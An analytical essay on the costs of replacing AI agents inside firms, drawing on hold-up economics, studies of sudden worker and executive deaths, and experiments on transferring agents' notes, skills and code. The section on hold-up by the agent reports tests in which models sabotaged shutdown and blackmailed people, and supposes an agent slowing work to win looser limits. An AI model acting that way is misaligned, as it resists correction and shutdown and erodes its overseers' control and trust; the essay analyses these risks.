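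Coase also reports that GM paid for some of the plants, but he regards this as normal practice for equipment that served a single customer. He cites a 1922 memorandum in which Fred Fisher suggested building on GM's property and leasing the plants. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether Fisher Body forced GM to pay. This is hard to settle because, as Klein points out, two well-informed parties can usually agree on new terms without wasting anything, so a higher price may be the only evidence of a successful hold-up.

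Coase also describes A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames in Milwaukee. GM was its main customer and much of its equipment was specific to GM's cars, yet the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without a merger. When Coase asked businessmen about the danger of hold-up in 1932, they told him that contracts could deal with it, and that the customer could buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant.

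On the other side, Klein cites a large body of research finding that firms were more likely to merge with a supplier when the relationship required more specific investment. This suggests that firms take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often hold-up happens. *The holdup game* describes the idea as well defined in theory but elusive in practice. The pump maker has good reason to guard against hold-up, but with the leading example still in dispute, it has little basis for assuming that its provider will attempt it.

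### Hold-up by the provider

A provider can exploit a dependent customer by raising its price. Klemperer and Farrell's work on switching costs explains why prices may start low and rise once customers are locked in. Suppose serving the pump maker costs any provider $100,000 a year, and switching providers costs the firm $60,000. In the second year, the incumbent can charge up to $160,000, because switching to a rival that charges $100,000 would cost the firm just as much in total. Providers competing for the contract anticipate this $60,000 profit, so they bid the first year's price down to $40,000.

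Over the two years, the firm pays $200,000, which is what the service costs. A steep price increase at renewal therefore doesn't prove that a customer has lost out overall. The customer does lose if few providers competed at the start, or if it became more dependent than anyone expected. The pump maker, for example, got no first-year discount for its agent's supplier notes, because nobody knew the agent would write them.

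Providers also have reasons not to hold up their customers. Klein and colleagues argue that the prospect of losing future business often restrains a supplier more than the courts do, although this works less well when a relationship is about to end. A provider that charges every customer the same published price would also deter new customers by raising it.

Terms can matter as much as price, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a provider that decides how much to spend on making its AI system less harmful. The customer can monitor the system and seek compensation, but it gains less from monitoring when it can't credibly threaten to leave. It therefore monitors less, and the provider does less to prevent harm because it faces a smaller risk of penalties. In the paper's numerical example, cutting the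 switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the probability of harm from 37% to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero.

These figures come from values that Burnat and Davidson chose to illustrate the model, not from data on real providers. The case for provider hold-up in AI therefore rests here on theory and on what economists know about other industries. Still, the theory assumes only that the provider wants to make money and that the customer would find it expensive to leave.

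### Hold-up by the agent

*Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) argues that the Fisher brothers did eventually hold up GM, but only after they had become its employees. They had lost their fortunes in the Depression and wanted to recover them. In March 1934, they threatened to leave together unless GM gave them a chance to profit from its rising share price. Lawyers for Du Pont, GM's main shareholder, advised that neither company could legally grant options on the stock, so senior executives of both companies offered the brothers options on 100,000 of the executives' own GM shares.

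GM owned every Fisher plant by then but did not know how to run them. The brothers had "purposely kept" the body business apart from the rest of the company, according to a letter from the time, and eight years after the merger GM's managers still knew little about it. Freeland adds that large independent makers of closed bodies had almost disappeared, so GM could not easily buy elsewhere. Buying Fisher had settled the disagreements over plants but left GM more exposed to hold-up by the people who ran them.

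An AI agent could benefit from more latitude, such as a higher spending limit, fewer checks or more tolerance when it breaks a rule, though it has no use for stock options. It could do worse work when denied that latitude, or keep records that a successor couldn't use, but it could not threaten to join a competitor.

Hold-up requires the agent to use the firm's dependence to get something. A firm can put up with a disobedient agent without being held up, because under the replacement rule it will tolerate any shortfall that costs less than switching, even if the agent has demanded nothing.

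Some test results come close to hold-up by an agent. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Blackmail, like hold-up, backs a demand with a threat, but an agent holding up a firm would threaten to withhold work the firm could not get elsewhere, rather than to cause harm. These experiments, like the resistance to replacement that Zhang and colleagues measured, show that some models will act against their principal to keep running, but they don't show an agent using what it has learned on the job to bargain for more freedom.

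Such bargaining could be hard to recognize because the agent would not have to state a demand. Suppose the pump maker raises its agent's spending limit from $50,000 to $100,000 because orders above the old limit kept arriving late. The managers who approved those orders may have been slow, or the agent may have prepared them slowly. The firm could find out by comparing how long the agent took to prepare orders just above and just below the old limit.

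## How much do firms lose when long-serving people leave?

The incumbent is safer when R is larger, but the pump maker's $2 million is only an estimate of R. Economists have measured R more carefully for human employees. This is hard mainly because people often leave for reasons that also affect the firm. For example, good employees may quit when they see trouble coming, and profits may then fall because of the trouble rather than their departure. Sudden deaths avoid most of this problem because they usually have little to do with how well the firm is doing.

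### Sudden deaths at small German firms

Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths among workers at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They included only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. On average, the workers who died were 47 and had been with the firm for nine and a half years.

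Jäger and Heining matched each of these workers with a similar worker who had not died. Four years before the death, the two were the same age and sex, had the same level of education and earned similar pay, and their firms had the same number of employees and similar average pay. The two groups of firms developed in parallel in the years just before the death, so the death probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

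Outsiders were not perfect substitutes for the workers who died. If they had been, each firm would have hired one replacement and its other employees' pay would not have changed. Instead, firms hired only 0.4 extra people on average in the first year, and another 0.3 over the next two. Coworkers' earnings also rose by €173, or about 0.6%, in the year after the death. Over five years, the extra earnings at an average firm totaled about €3,300, or 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year.

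The firms probably paid more to keep experienced staff, who had become more valuable to them. If the extra pay had been compensation for a sadder or more dangerous workplace, more of the coworkers should have left, but slightly fewer did.

### How a small raise implies a large cost

Jäger and Heining inferred from these small raises that replacing a worker costs about two years' pay. They reasoned that a firm with too few workers can hire an outsider or raise pay so that fewer of its staff leave, and that it will do both until one more worker costs the same either way. They could therefore estimate the cost of hiring from what firms spent on keeping people.

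The 2024 revision of the study, by Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, includes a rough version of this calculation. Over five years, the firms paid each coworker an extra €534, and each coworker stayed an average of 0.022 years longer. The firms therefore paid about €24,300, or roughly a year's salary, for each additional year of work from an experienced employee. They would have had little reason to do this if they could cheaply hire an equally good outsider.

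The full model gives the cost of one more hire, *H*, as

*H* = (1 + 1/*η*) × (*w* − *m*)

Here *w* is what the firm pays its existing staff and *m* is what it pays new hires. If the difference between them grows by 1%, the share of staff who stay grows by *η*%. When *η* is small, a raise persuades few people to stay, yet the firm has to give it to everyone, so a firm that still gives raises must find hiring very expensive.

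Jäger and Heining estimated *η* at between 0.2 and 0.3. If *η* were 0.25 and the pay difference were €14,000 (an invented figure), *H* would be €70,000. Their actual estimates of *H* ranged from €65,000 to €84,000, or 2.3 to 3 years' pay.

Firms' responses to the deaths also show that each additional hire costs more than the one before. In the model, if every hire cost the same, firms would have made up the whole loss by hiring and would not have raised anyone's pay.

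The revision gives a wider range, from 65% to 278% of annual pay. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that coworkers earned more partly because they worked longer hours, since the main records don't show hours. The results also depend on how sensitive the firm's customers are to price. When Jäger and colleagues assumed a much higher sensitivity, the cost rose to 440% of annual pay, but they rejected that version because it implied that new hires earned minus €63,000 a year. The study is therefore stronger evidence that replacement is expensive than of exactly how much it costs.

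By contrast, surveys of what firms spend on recruiting, hiring and training typically find about one month's pay. Even the revision's lowest estimate is nearly eight times that. Jäger and colleagues argue that surveys miss the extra pay that keeps other staff from leaving and the time it takes to learn whether a new person suits the job. Surveys also miss tacit knowledge, which people use at work but haven't written down or can't. Newcomers pick it up slowly, and training budgets don't include the cost of the mistakes they make in the meantime.

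The kind of departure may also explain part of the difference. These firms were small and had no warning, and the smallest were affected most. A large company that loses one of 200 accountants would probably be affected less.

### Who is hardest to replace?

Presumably, long-serving workers are especially hard to replace, since they have had more time to learn how the firm works. In the revised study, only the deaths of people with more than ten years at the firm had a statistically significant effect on coworkers' pay over the full five years. But according to the 2022 version, its estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal effects for long-serving and newer staff.

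The pattern is clearer for specialized work. Jäger and Heining counted an occupation as specialized if pay in it rises steeply with experience. When someone in a highly specialized job died, coworkers in the same broad occupation earned €322 more the following year, while those in other occupations earned €364 less, probably because their work was worth less without the specialist. For example, if a machine shop loses its only toolmaker, its salespeople may have less to sell.

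The local labour market may matter too, since a mechanical engineer should be easier to replace in a city with many others than in one with few. In the 2022 version, coworkers' pay in specialized jobs rose by €440 where the occupation was locally scarce and by €111 where it was common. In the revision, estimated replacement costs are still about twice as high where the occupation is scarce, but the differences in pay are no longer statistically significant. There is also no strong evidence in the revision that scarcity matters more for specialized jobs.

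### Unique knowledge or an unusual mix?

Economists disagree about what makes an experienced worker hard to replace. Gary Becker's 1962 explanation is firm-specific human capital, meaning skills and knowledge that make a person more productive at one firm but not at others. For example, the pump maker's last human buyer might know which foreman at a foundry can move an order up the queue, which is valuable to the pump maker but worthless to a hospital or a bank.

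Edward Lazear objected in 2009 that skills that seem firm-specific may be an unusual mix of general ones. Suppose a buyer at a pump maker can read engineering drawings, speaks Mandarin and understands customs law. Many employers want one of these skills, but few want all three. She would probably earn less elsewhere, and the pump maker would struggle to replace her, even though none of her skills is specific to the firm.

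The two explanations suggest different ways to find a successor. If Becker is right, no outsider has the missing knowledge, so the successor has to learn it at the firm, preferably from the person who is leaving. If Lazear is right, a suitable person may already exist, so it makes sense to search more widely. The firm could also split the job between an engineer who speaks Mandarin and a customs specialist.

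The German results offer some support for both theories. Greater difficulty replacing workers in thin markets would favour Lazear, because the number of outsiders would matter less if none of them had the necessary knowledge. But the firms had made up most of their staff shortage by the second year, while coworkers' pay stayed higher for about four years. This suggests that new hires took time to become as useful as the old staff, as Becker's theory predicts. Pay may also have stayed higher because firms find it hard to take back a raise.

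### Executives, founders and inventors

A death brings grief and a change of leadership as well as the loss of one person's skills. To separate these effects, *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examined chief executives' hospital stays, using records from 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day stay reduced a firm's operating profitability by 5.8%, or half a percentage point. The result also held among firms that kept the same chief executive, so a change of leadership cannot explain it.

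Ten days in hospital usually means a much longer absence from work. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay. Losing other senior managers in this way had about half as large an effect. Firms suffered more in industries with highly educated staff.

Founders seem to be much harder to do without. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs in Norway. Sales at larger startups fell about 60% below what they would otherwise have been, and smaller startups were more likely to close. Becker and Hvide attribute the losses mainly to what was special about the founder rather than to the disruption of changing leaders. Early employees can matter too. A study of 25,000 American startups that lost a founder or an early employee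 found lasting declines in employment, revenue and productivity (described in NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*).

When an inventor dies, some of the loss falls on their collaborators. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, followed American inventors after a co-inventor's early death. An earlier version of the paper covered 4,714 deaths. Eight years after the death, the survivors' earnings were 4% lower and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams, whose members had become more productive together through shared experience that an equally talented new partner would lack.

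### Why share prices sometimes rise

Johnson and colleagues' 1985 study of share prices after sudden deaths covered only 33 chief executives and 20 other executives. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2024), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth studied 152 chief executives of listed American firms who died suddenly between 1980 and 2012. Share prices fell by about 1% on average over the four days around the news, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But the price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth.

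| Chief executive who died | Average change in share price over four days |
|---|---|
| Under 59 | −3.4% |
| Over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founder | −5.9% |
| Old founder | +7.0% |
| Head of one of the smallest third of firms | −6.7% |
| Head of one of the largest third of firms | +1.6% |

These price changes exclude the effect of movements in the wider market. Prices were especially likely to rise when the executive was both old and long-serving. However, age, tenure, firm size and the other characteristics that Jenter and colleagues measured account for only a small part of the variation in them.

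A rise in the share price after an executive's death could mean that the firm keeps his relationships without having to pay him, as Shleifer and Vishny suggested, or that a lenient board had kept a poor executive. Jenter and colleagues did not set out to decide between these explanations, but their later results bear on the question. Firms whose share price rose most became more profitable, and over three years they failed 5.7 percentage points less often than comparable firms. Firms whose price fell most failed 8.5 points more often.

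Firms became more likely to survive after the deaths that investors welcomed. This would be surprising if the executives had been the best people available to run them and were merely overpaid, so the results fit the lenient-board explanation better. They don't exclude Shleifer and Vishny's explanation, because ending an executive's perks and pet projects could also improve profits.

The change in share price reflects both the cost of the changeover and how much better or worse the successor is expected to be, so it does not measure R alone. A firm could lose a lot of knowledge when its chief executive dies and still be better off without him. Long service makes both effects more likely, since it gives an executive time to learn the business and to become entrenched.

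### What carries over to AI agents

Most of these losses followed unplanned departures. Advance notice seems to make departures much less costly. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, studied small retail sales teams whose members had to announce in advance that they were leaving. They found that 10% higher turnover cost only about as much as a 0.6% wage increase, including the costs of being short-staffed, settling in new people, colleagues' time spent on recruiting and lower morale after an announcement. Kuhn and Yu attribute this low cost to the employer's personnel policies. Shop work may also require less firm-specific knowledge than many other jobs.

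A firm that chooses when to replace someone can gain from it. When investors replace a startup's founder, the company often does badly afterwards, but it may have been in trouble already. To separate the effect of the replacement from any earlier trouble, Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, used changes to non-compete laws in 14 American states, which affected how many outside executives were available to hire. They found that replacing the founder improved performance. These investors could wait until they had found someone better, unlike the firms in Becker and Hvide's study, whose founders left without warning.

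Replacing an AI agent will usually be more like a planned departure than a sudden death. The pump maker can run its incumbent alongside the successor for some months, and it keeps the incumbent's notes and scripts. The more of these the successor can use, the less the firm should lose. An unexpected outage is more like a chief executive's stay in hospital, because the agent comes back with everything it had before.

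Lazear's problem should also be smaller. A general-purpose model can read engineering drawings, write Mandarin and explain customs law, so the pump maker does not have to search for a rare combination of skills. Becker's problem remains, because any model starts without information specific to the firm, such as which of its 400 suppliers ships late in December.

In other ways, an AI agent could be harder to replace than a person. The German firms had about 13 other employees on average, some of whom could take over part of the work, whereas the pump maker has one experienced buyer left. She may have learned how to phrase requests to the agent and which of its warnings to ignore. Some of that shared experience would be lost if the firm replaced the agent, as it was for the inventors.

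The German estimates are a rough check on the pump maker's figures. By those estimates, replacing all three of its buyers would have cost about $160,000 to $670,000 in total if each had earned $80,000 a year. The firm expects a new agent's early mistakes to cost it $1.2 million. The firm may be too pessimistic, or it may depend more on the agent than it ever did on its buyers.

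## What do AI agents build up inside an organization, and can a successor use it?

The pump maker's estimate of $1.2 million in early mistakes assumes that a new agent would have to relearn much of what the old one knows. An experienced human buyer carries most of that knowledge in her head, but AI agents mostly keep theirs in files because, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job*, a model's weights rarely change once it is in use. In principle, the firm could copy every file to a successor. How much that would help depends on what the old agent left out of the files and how well a different model can use what is in them.

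### What the purchasing agent has written

The table shows a plausible arrangement for the pump maker. Real products differ, especially in what they let a customer export.

| What accumulates | Who can read it | Can the firm export it? | What a successor would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, such as rules for comparing quotes | Whoever set up the agent | Usually, as text, but not the provider's own hidden instructions | Why each rule exists |
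| Memory files: notes on 400 suppliers | The firm if it stores them, otherwise only what the provider's product displays | Depends on the product and the contract | Anything the agent noticed but didn't write down |
| Reusable skills, such as a written procedure for disputing an invoice | Anyone with access to the files | Usually, as text | Steps the incumbent took out of habit |
| Scripts and custom tools: sixty price-list converters | Programmers, but probably not buyers | Yes, if they run on the firm's computers | Which odd cases each script handles on purpose |
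| Integrations with accounting and the warehouse | The firm's technical staff and the provider | Its own settings, but not the provider's connectors | Logins, and workarounds for quirks in the firm's systems |
| Test sets: past orders with the right decision marked | The firm, or users of the provider's dashboard | Often | Who decided which answers were right |
| Conventions with other agents, such as a code that tells the warehouse agent to hold a delivery for inspection | Anyone who searches the message logs | Only as logs | The convention itself |

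Conventions are easy to overlook because no single document contains them. If a new purchasing agent left out the inspection code, the warehouse agent would shelve unchecked castings, and neither agent would report an error.

A good test set makes an agent easier to replace, because the firm can test a successor before relying on it. But if the incumbent decided which answers were correct, a successor might fail just for making different choices.

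Often nobody in a firm could fill in such a table. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026) describes organizations where engineers keep prompts with their code, marketing staff keep brand guidance in custom assistants, and lawyers leave their analysis in private chats. Each department can work this way, but the people who sign the contracts can't tell what the firm would lose if a contract ended. Zinner calls this state fragmented and argues that running a model on the firm's own hardware does not fix it.

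### Files without reasons

Zinner uses an invented company whose AI contract ends on a Friday to show the difference between having files and having a capability. On Monday, the programmers still have a record of every argument about their code. The policy staff have all their finished documents but can no longer explain them, because the reasoning was in conversations that ended with the contract. They have lost track of their sources, the suggestions they rejected, the corrections that had become rules, and who was authorized to approve what.

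The pump maker could have the same trouble with one line in its notes, such as "Do not buy castings from Harrow." The reason may be a cracked batch or a price dispute that ended a year ago. A buyer with the authority to impose the ban may have done so, or the agent may have inferred it from one late delivery. Without knowing which, a successor may overpay for years if it obeys the note or buy cracked castings if it ignores it.

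In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much extra work a successor does when it inherits only files. They interrupted a coding agent during 75 software repairs and had three models take over the half-finished code, with 2,172 takeovers in total. With the code alone, the typical successor took between 49 and 175 steps, depending on the model. A full log of the first agent's work cut the number of steps by nearly 60%, and written notes cut it by 20% to 46%.

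The effect on success was smaller. The log raised one model's success rate from 46% to 52% and another's from 34% to 49%, while notes made no statistically clear difference for two of the three models. Successors with only the files had to do the most work when the first agent had already responded to a failed test, because they couldn't see what had failed or why the code had changed.

These successors could at least rerun the tests. But the pump maker's new agent can't find out by testing which suppliers shipped late last December, so it needs either the notes or the original order records.

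Even careful notes omit what their writer takes for granted. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports robot experiments in which notes written by GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash. But GPT-6 Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so it never wrote that down, and the habit did not transfer. This is tacit knowledge, much like a human expert's. A purchasing agent that always asks foundries for a test certificate might likewise never record that it does so.

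### Can a different model use the notes?

Tablan and colleagues had two models handle 97 customer-service tasks for a bank, four times each. After every conversation, the model wrote down a rule for next time. If it had failed, the researchers showed it the correct steps before it wrote the rule. Each model then tried the tasks again using the other's finished notes. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

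| Model | No notes | Own notes, average of four attempts | Own notes, fourth attempt | The other model's finished notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 17% | 24% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 40% | 49% | 31% |

Both models did better with inherited notes than with none. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, but Claude gained much less from Mistral's notes than from its own. If a firm replaced Claude with Mistral and kept the notes, its success rate would still fall from 49% to 29%, because the notes did not make up for the weaker model.

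These results probably overstate how much inherited notes help. The models wrote the notes while working on the same 97 tasks that the researchers later used to test the transfer, and the researchers supplied correct answers during that work. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) reports less encouraging results with two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen. Each model took notes on 48 invented work histories, and both then answered 160 questions about each history. With their own notes, Qwen scored 47% and Llama scored 38%, but Qwen scored only 34% with Llama's notes. A firm that upgraded from Llama to Qwen and kept the old notes would therefore have got worse answers than before.

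Llama scored 10 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, so the main problem was poor notes rather than unfamiliar ones. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the accuracy lost through note-taking to facts the writer left out or garbled. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help.

Structured records transferred much better. When the models filled in a fixed form, with entries such as a project and its deadline, changing the writer made almost no difference, and accuracy was between 84% and 99%. But Goyal and Ray had designed the form to suit their histories. A purchasing form could easily hold delivery times and discounts, but it would have no obvious place to note that a foundry's manager stops replying if anyone chases him twice.

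Keeping the original histories also let Qwen rebuild its notes to at least 90% of the normal standard in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of $0.76. Llama never reached that standard because it hit its output limit before finishing. Neither model succeeded in any case when it had only the old notes.

A firm can also lose access to notes it still has. Agents often find old records through a search index, and changing the software that builds the index requires converting every record. In Goyal and Ray's test, a full conversion raised accuracy by 12 points, but converting half the records raised it by only 5. The system kept running and gave no error message.

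Sometimes a successor does better without inherited notes. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48% on 301 test questions with no memory of past work. Every existing memory method tested lowered that score, though the paper's new method raised it to 52%. In *MemCollab* (2026), notes drawn from a large model's work lowered a smaller model's score on a mathematics test by about eight points. Both papers promote a method of their own, which creates an incentive to show the alternatives doing badly. Still, the pump maker should not assume that old notes are harmless.

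None of these experiments took place in a working firm. There appears to be no published measurement of what a real company gained or lost by handing one agent's notes to another.

### Notes based on earlier notes

A firm that replaces its agent every year may end up with notes that summarize older notes. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this kind of handover with 56 small puzzle worlds whose rules the agents had to work out. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

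All six models learned less in the chain than when they worked alone. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.6 points out of 5 in the later rounds alone and 4.1 in the chain. For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents ended up doing about as well as a single agent had after four rounds, and the other two did worse.

Newcomers did about as well as the single agent when they received the complete record instead of a note, so the change of agent was not the cause. But the newcomers were copies of the same model, and a different model might have had more trouble.

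Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Liu let each writer consult the complete record but kept the 300-character limit. In the worlds where the chain had done worst, this recovered 70% of the loss for one of the two strongest models and 82% for the other. Asking writers to list what they had confirmed and ruled out helped little.

Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only after several rounds, so an agent can't write them down before then. Suppose the first batch of castings a foundry makes after its summer shutdown tends to crack. An agent in its first year sees one bad batch and has no reason to mention the date in its summary. Its successor sees another the following September. The successor could spot the pattern if the firm had kept the inspection reports, but not if it had kept only the summary. Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be as large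 as in these puzzles, but keeping the original records is an easy precaution.

### Instructions and skills

Standing instructions are easy to copy, but their effect on another model is hard to predict. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), instructions tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy on a reasoning test by an average of 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers raised the average score and 16 lowered it.

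*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that changing the model also had little effect on how reliably an agent followed its rules. Compliance under pressure differed by at most 3.3 percentage points between three models. Even a small difference may be worth checking for an agent that can commit $50,000 without approval.

Skills, meaning written procedures that an agent can reuse, often transfer well:

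- *SkillGen* (2026) tested 120 combinations in which one model used another's skill. In 42% of them, the skill raised the score by more than five points, but in 30% it lowered it.
- In *WikiSkill* (2026), models frequently did better with inherited skills than with the ones they had developed themselves.
- In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), robot skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 13% to 70%, although the test covered only six easy tasks with five trials each.

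The strongest models did not always produce the best skills. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that skills based on several models' experience reached 73% accuracy, compared with 36% to 59% for skills based on a single model's. A procedure for reading PDF files that suited one professional role lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points in another, because the two roles required different things from the same documents.

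Much of a skill's value may come from later corrections. In *SkillRevise* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 36% of tasks with no skill and 40% with a skill that an AI model had written in one attempt. When that skill was revised up to three times based on its failures, GPT-5.5 completed 62%. If the pump maker exported only the original procedure for disputing invoices, it would probably lose most of what made the procedure useful.

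### Taking over unfinished work and old code

A strong successor may do better without its predecessor's history. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through software repairs, replacing the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Opus solved 79% of the tasks when working alone from the start. When it inherited Haiku's code and full history, it solved 69%, at more than twice the cost. Starting over would have been cheaper, even counting the money already spent on Haiku.

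Keeping Haiku's code but discarding its history raised the success rate to 72%. The same change raised the success rate more for a pair of GPT models, from 68% to 80%. But when the weaker model took over from the stronger one, discarding the history made results worse in both families. Whether a predecessor's reasoning helps or misleads its successor seems to depend on how good the predecessor was.

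The pump maker could therefore try giving a stronger successor the scripts but not the old agent's working logs. Starting from nothing would be a bigger handicap here than it was for Opus, because each repair task came with a description of the problem, whereas facts about 400 suppliers might take months to relearn.

Code written by agents can also be harder for a successor to change. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, researchers removed working functions from real software and had agents rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the same tests as the human originals, then asked the agents to make a further change to both versions. Success rates were up to 13 percentage points lower on the agents' code, though they were equal or higher in four of the sixteen comparisons. The gap averaged 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for reorganizing existing code.

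Standard measures of code complexity generally did not explain the gap. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, two of the pump maker's scripts might convert price lists equally well until a supplier leaves a price blank, which one script rejects and the other treats as zero.

The researchers did not test how well people maintain agents' code, which would have required recruiting many developers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites a study of about 304,000 code changes written by AI. The study found about 485,000 problems, mostly signs of poor design, and 24% of those it tracked were still present in the latest version of the code. Schieferdecker gives no comparable figure for human code, so this does not show that agents leave more problems behind than people do.

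### Software production lock-in

A firm can own all its software and still depend on one agent to change it. Schieferdecker calls this software production lock-in, and distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of software that runs on only one company's platform. It arises when a firm fits its development methods, tests, tools and staff skills to a particular model or AI platform. Specifications and tests used to be mainly for people, but now they also steer the agent, so a firm may write them to suit the agent it has.

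The pump maker's sixty scripts show how this could happen. The firm owns the scripts and can run them without the agent, but someone has to update them when suppliers change their price lists. If the instructions and tests for updating them work well only with the incumbent agent, the firm will have to keep that agent or rebuild the update process before switching.

Schieferdecker supports the argument mainly with research on why customers get stuck with cloud computing providers, and does not measure how much this kind of lock-in costs firms that use AI. The transfer experiments suggest that the lock-in may be weaker than Schieferdecker fears, because models can often use each other's instructions and skills. But those experiments usually moved one kind of material at a time. A firm changing its coding agent would have to move its instructions, tests, tools and notes together, and a problem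 with any one of them could make the others less useful.

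## Would learning on the job make an AI agent's knowledge impossible to transfer?

The pump maker's agent keeps what it learns in files, which the firm can at least copy. An agent could instead store its experience in the model itself through continual learning, which updates the model's weights from its work after deployment. Such an agent would order earlier from a foundry whose December shipments run late, but it would have no note of the reason, and nobody could find that reason among the model's billions of weights.

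Some companies present this kind of dependence as a benefit. Cheng (2026), in *Engram*, published by the investor Kleiner Perkins, promises customers of the startup Engram a memory that becomes "more deeply tied to how that organization works". Such knowledge would be harder to move than a folder of notes, but there are several ways to extract it, most of which depend on who controls the model's weights and what the firm has kept.

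### Learning in files and learning in weights

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well agents improve with experience, describes both kinds of learning with one equation. In simplified notation, it is

(*W*₁, *F*₁) = *U*(*W*₀, *F*₀, *E*)

*W* is the model's weights, *F* is everything the agent keeps outside them, *E* is its new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns experience into changes. An agent that writes notes changes only *F*, while one that learns in its weights changes *W* and may leave *F* as it was.

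The pump maker can read *F* and delete any wrong line. It can't do the same with *W*, because training spreads each lesson over many numbers that also serve other purposes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that developers have no reliable way to roll back errors learned this way. The firm could restore last month's weights, but the agent would lose everything it had learned since.

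Learning in weights also has advantages over keeping notes, which an agent has to find and reread for every job. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Dan Biderman says a trained model can sometimes answer in 100 tokens (word fragments) where the best general models would use 100,000. He adds that some of what a team knows, such as its priorities, rarely appears in any one document. Biderman is describing his own product, but his second point would apply to most firms.

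### Why new learning overwrites old

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training that improves one task can damage others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, sort the classic remedies into four families:

- Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Some of the experience therefore stays in a store of examples outside the weights.
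- Regularization discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.
- Gradient-based methods steer each update away from directions that would interfere with old tasks.
- Architecture-based methods give each task its own part of the model, or add new parts.

A typical regularization method trains the model to minimize

*error on new work* + *c* × Σ *kᵢ* × (*wᵢ* − *vᵢ*)²

*vᵢ* is a weight's old value, *wᵢ* is its new value, and *kᵢ* measures how much the old tasks depend on it. The developer chooses *c*. If *c* is zero, a purchasing agent that learns new customs rules may forget how to check invoices. If *c* is very large, the agent will hardly learn the customs rules.

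Newer methods train a model on its own attempts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees an expert's example, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. One model learned three skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

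Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It then answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Training on the text of the articles alone gave 9%. A model that received the right article along with each question scored 91%, so for plain facts, training the knowledge into the weights worked no better than supplying it in a file would have.

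In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a closely related method. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Its mathematics score rose from 33% to 56% after the mathematics stage but fell back to 34% by the end, and its tool-use score ended at 10%. A more established form of reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, improved the model's mathematics less at first but left it better than it started in every category.

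*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the method that Wang and colleagues tested, and found that the method preserved old abilities well after training on one coding task. The damage appeared over several successive rounds of training. An agent that learned every week for two years would go through about a hundred rounds, far more than in any of these experiments.

Forgetting can affect an agent's obedience as well as its skill. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which training models on one task after another weakened their instruction following and safety training. As an agent learns on the job and becomes harder to replace, its principal could therefore also have more reason to replace it. Partly because of this risk, Tablan and colleagues count a new round of evaluation and safety checks among the burdens of every weight update.

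### What companies use and what they are still building

Most agents still had fixed weights in late 2026. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static". All 17 systems tested in *Continual Learning Exam* had fixed weights. The test included 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and later levels built on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 48% of the levels and completed all five in 23% of the tasks. Some levels may just have been hard, but the scores suggest that keeping notes has not solved the problem of learning from experience.

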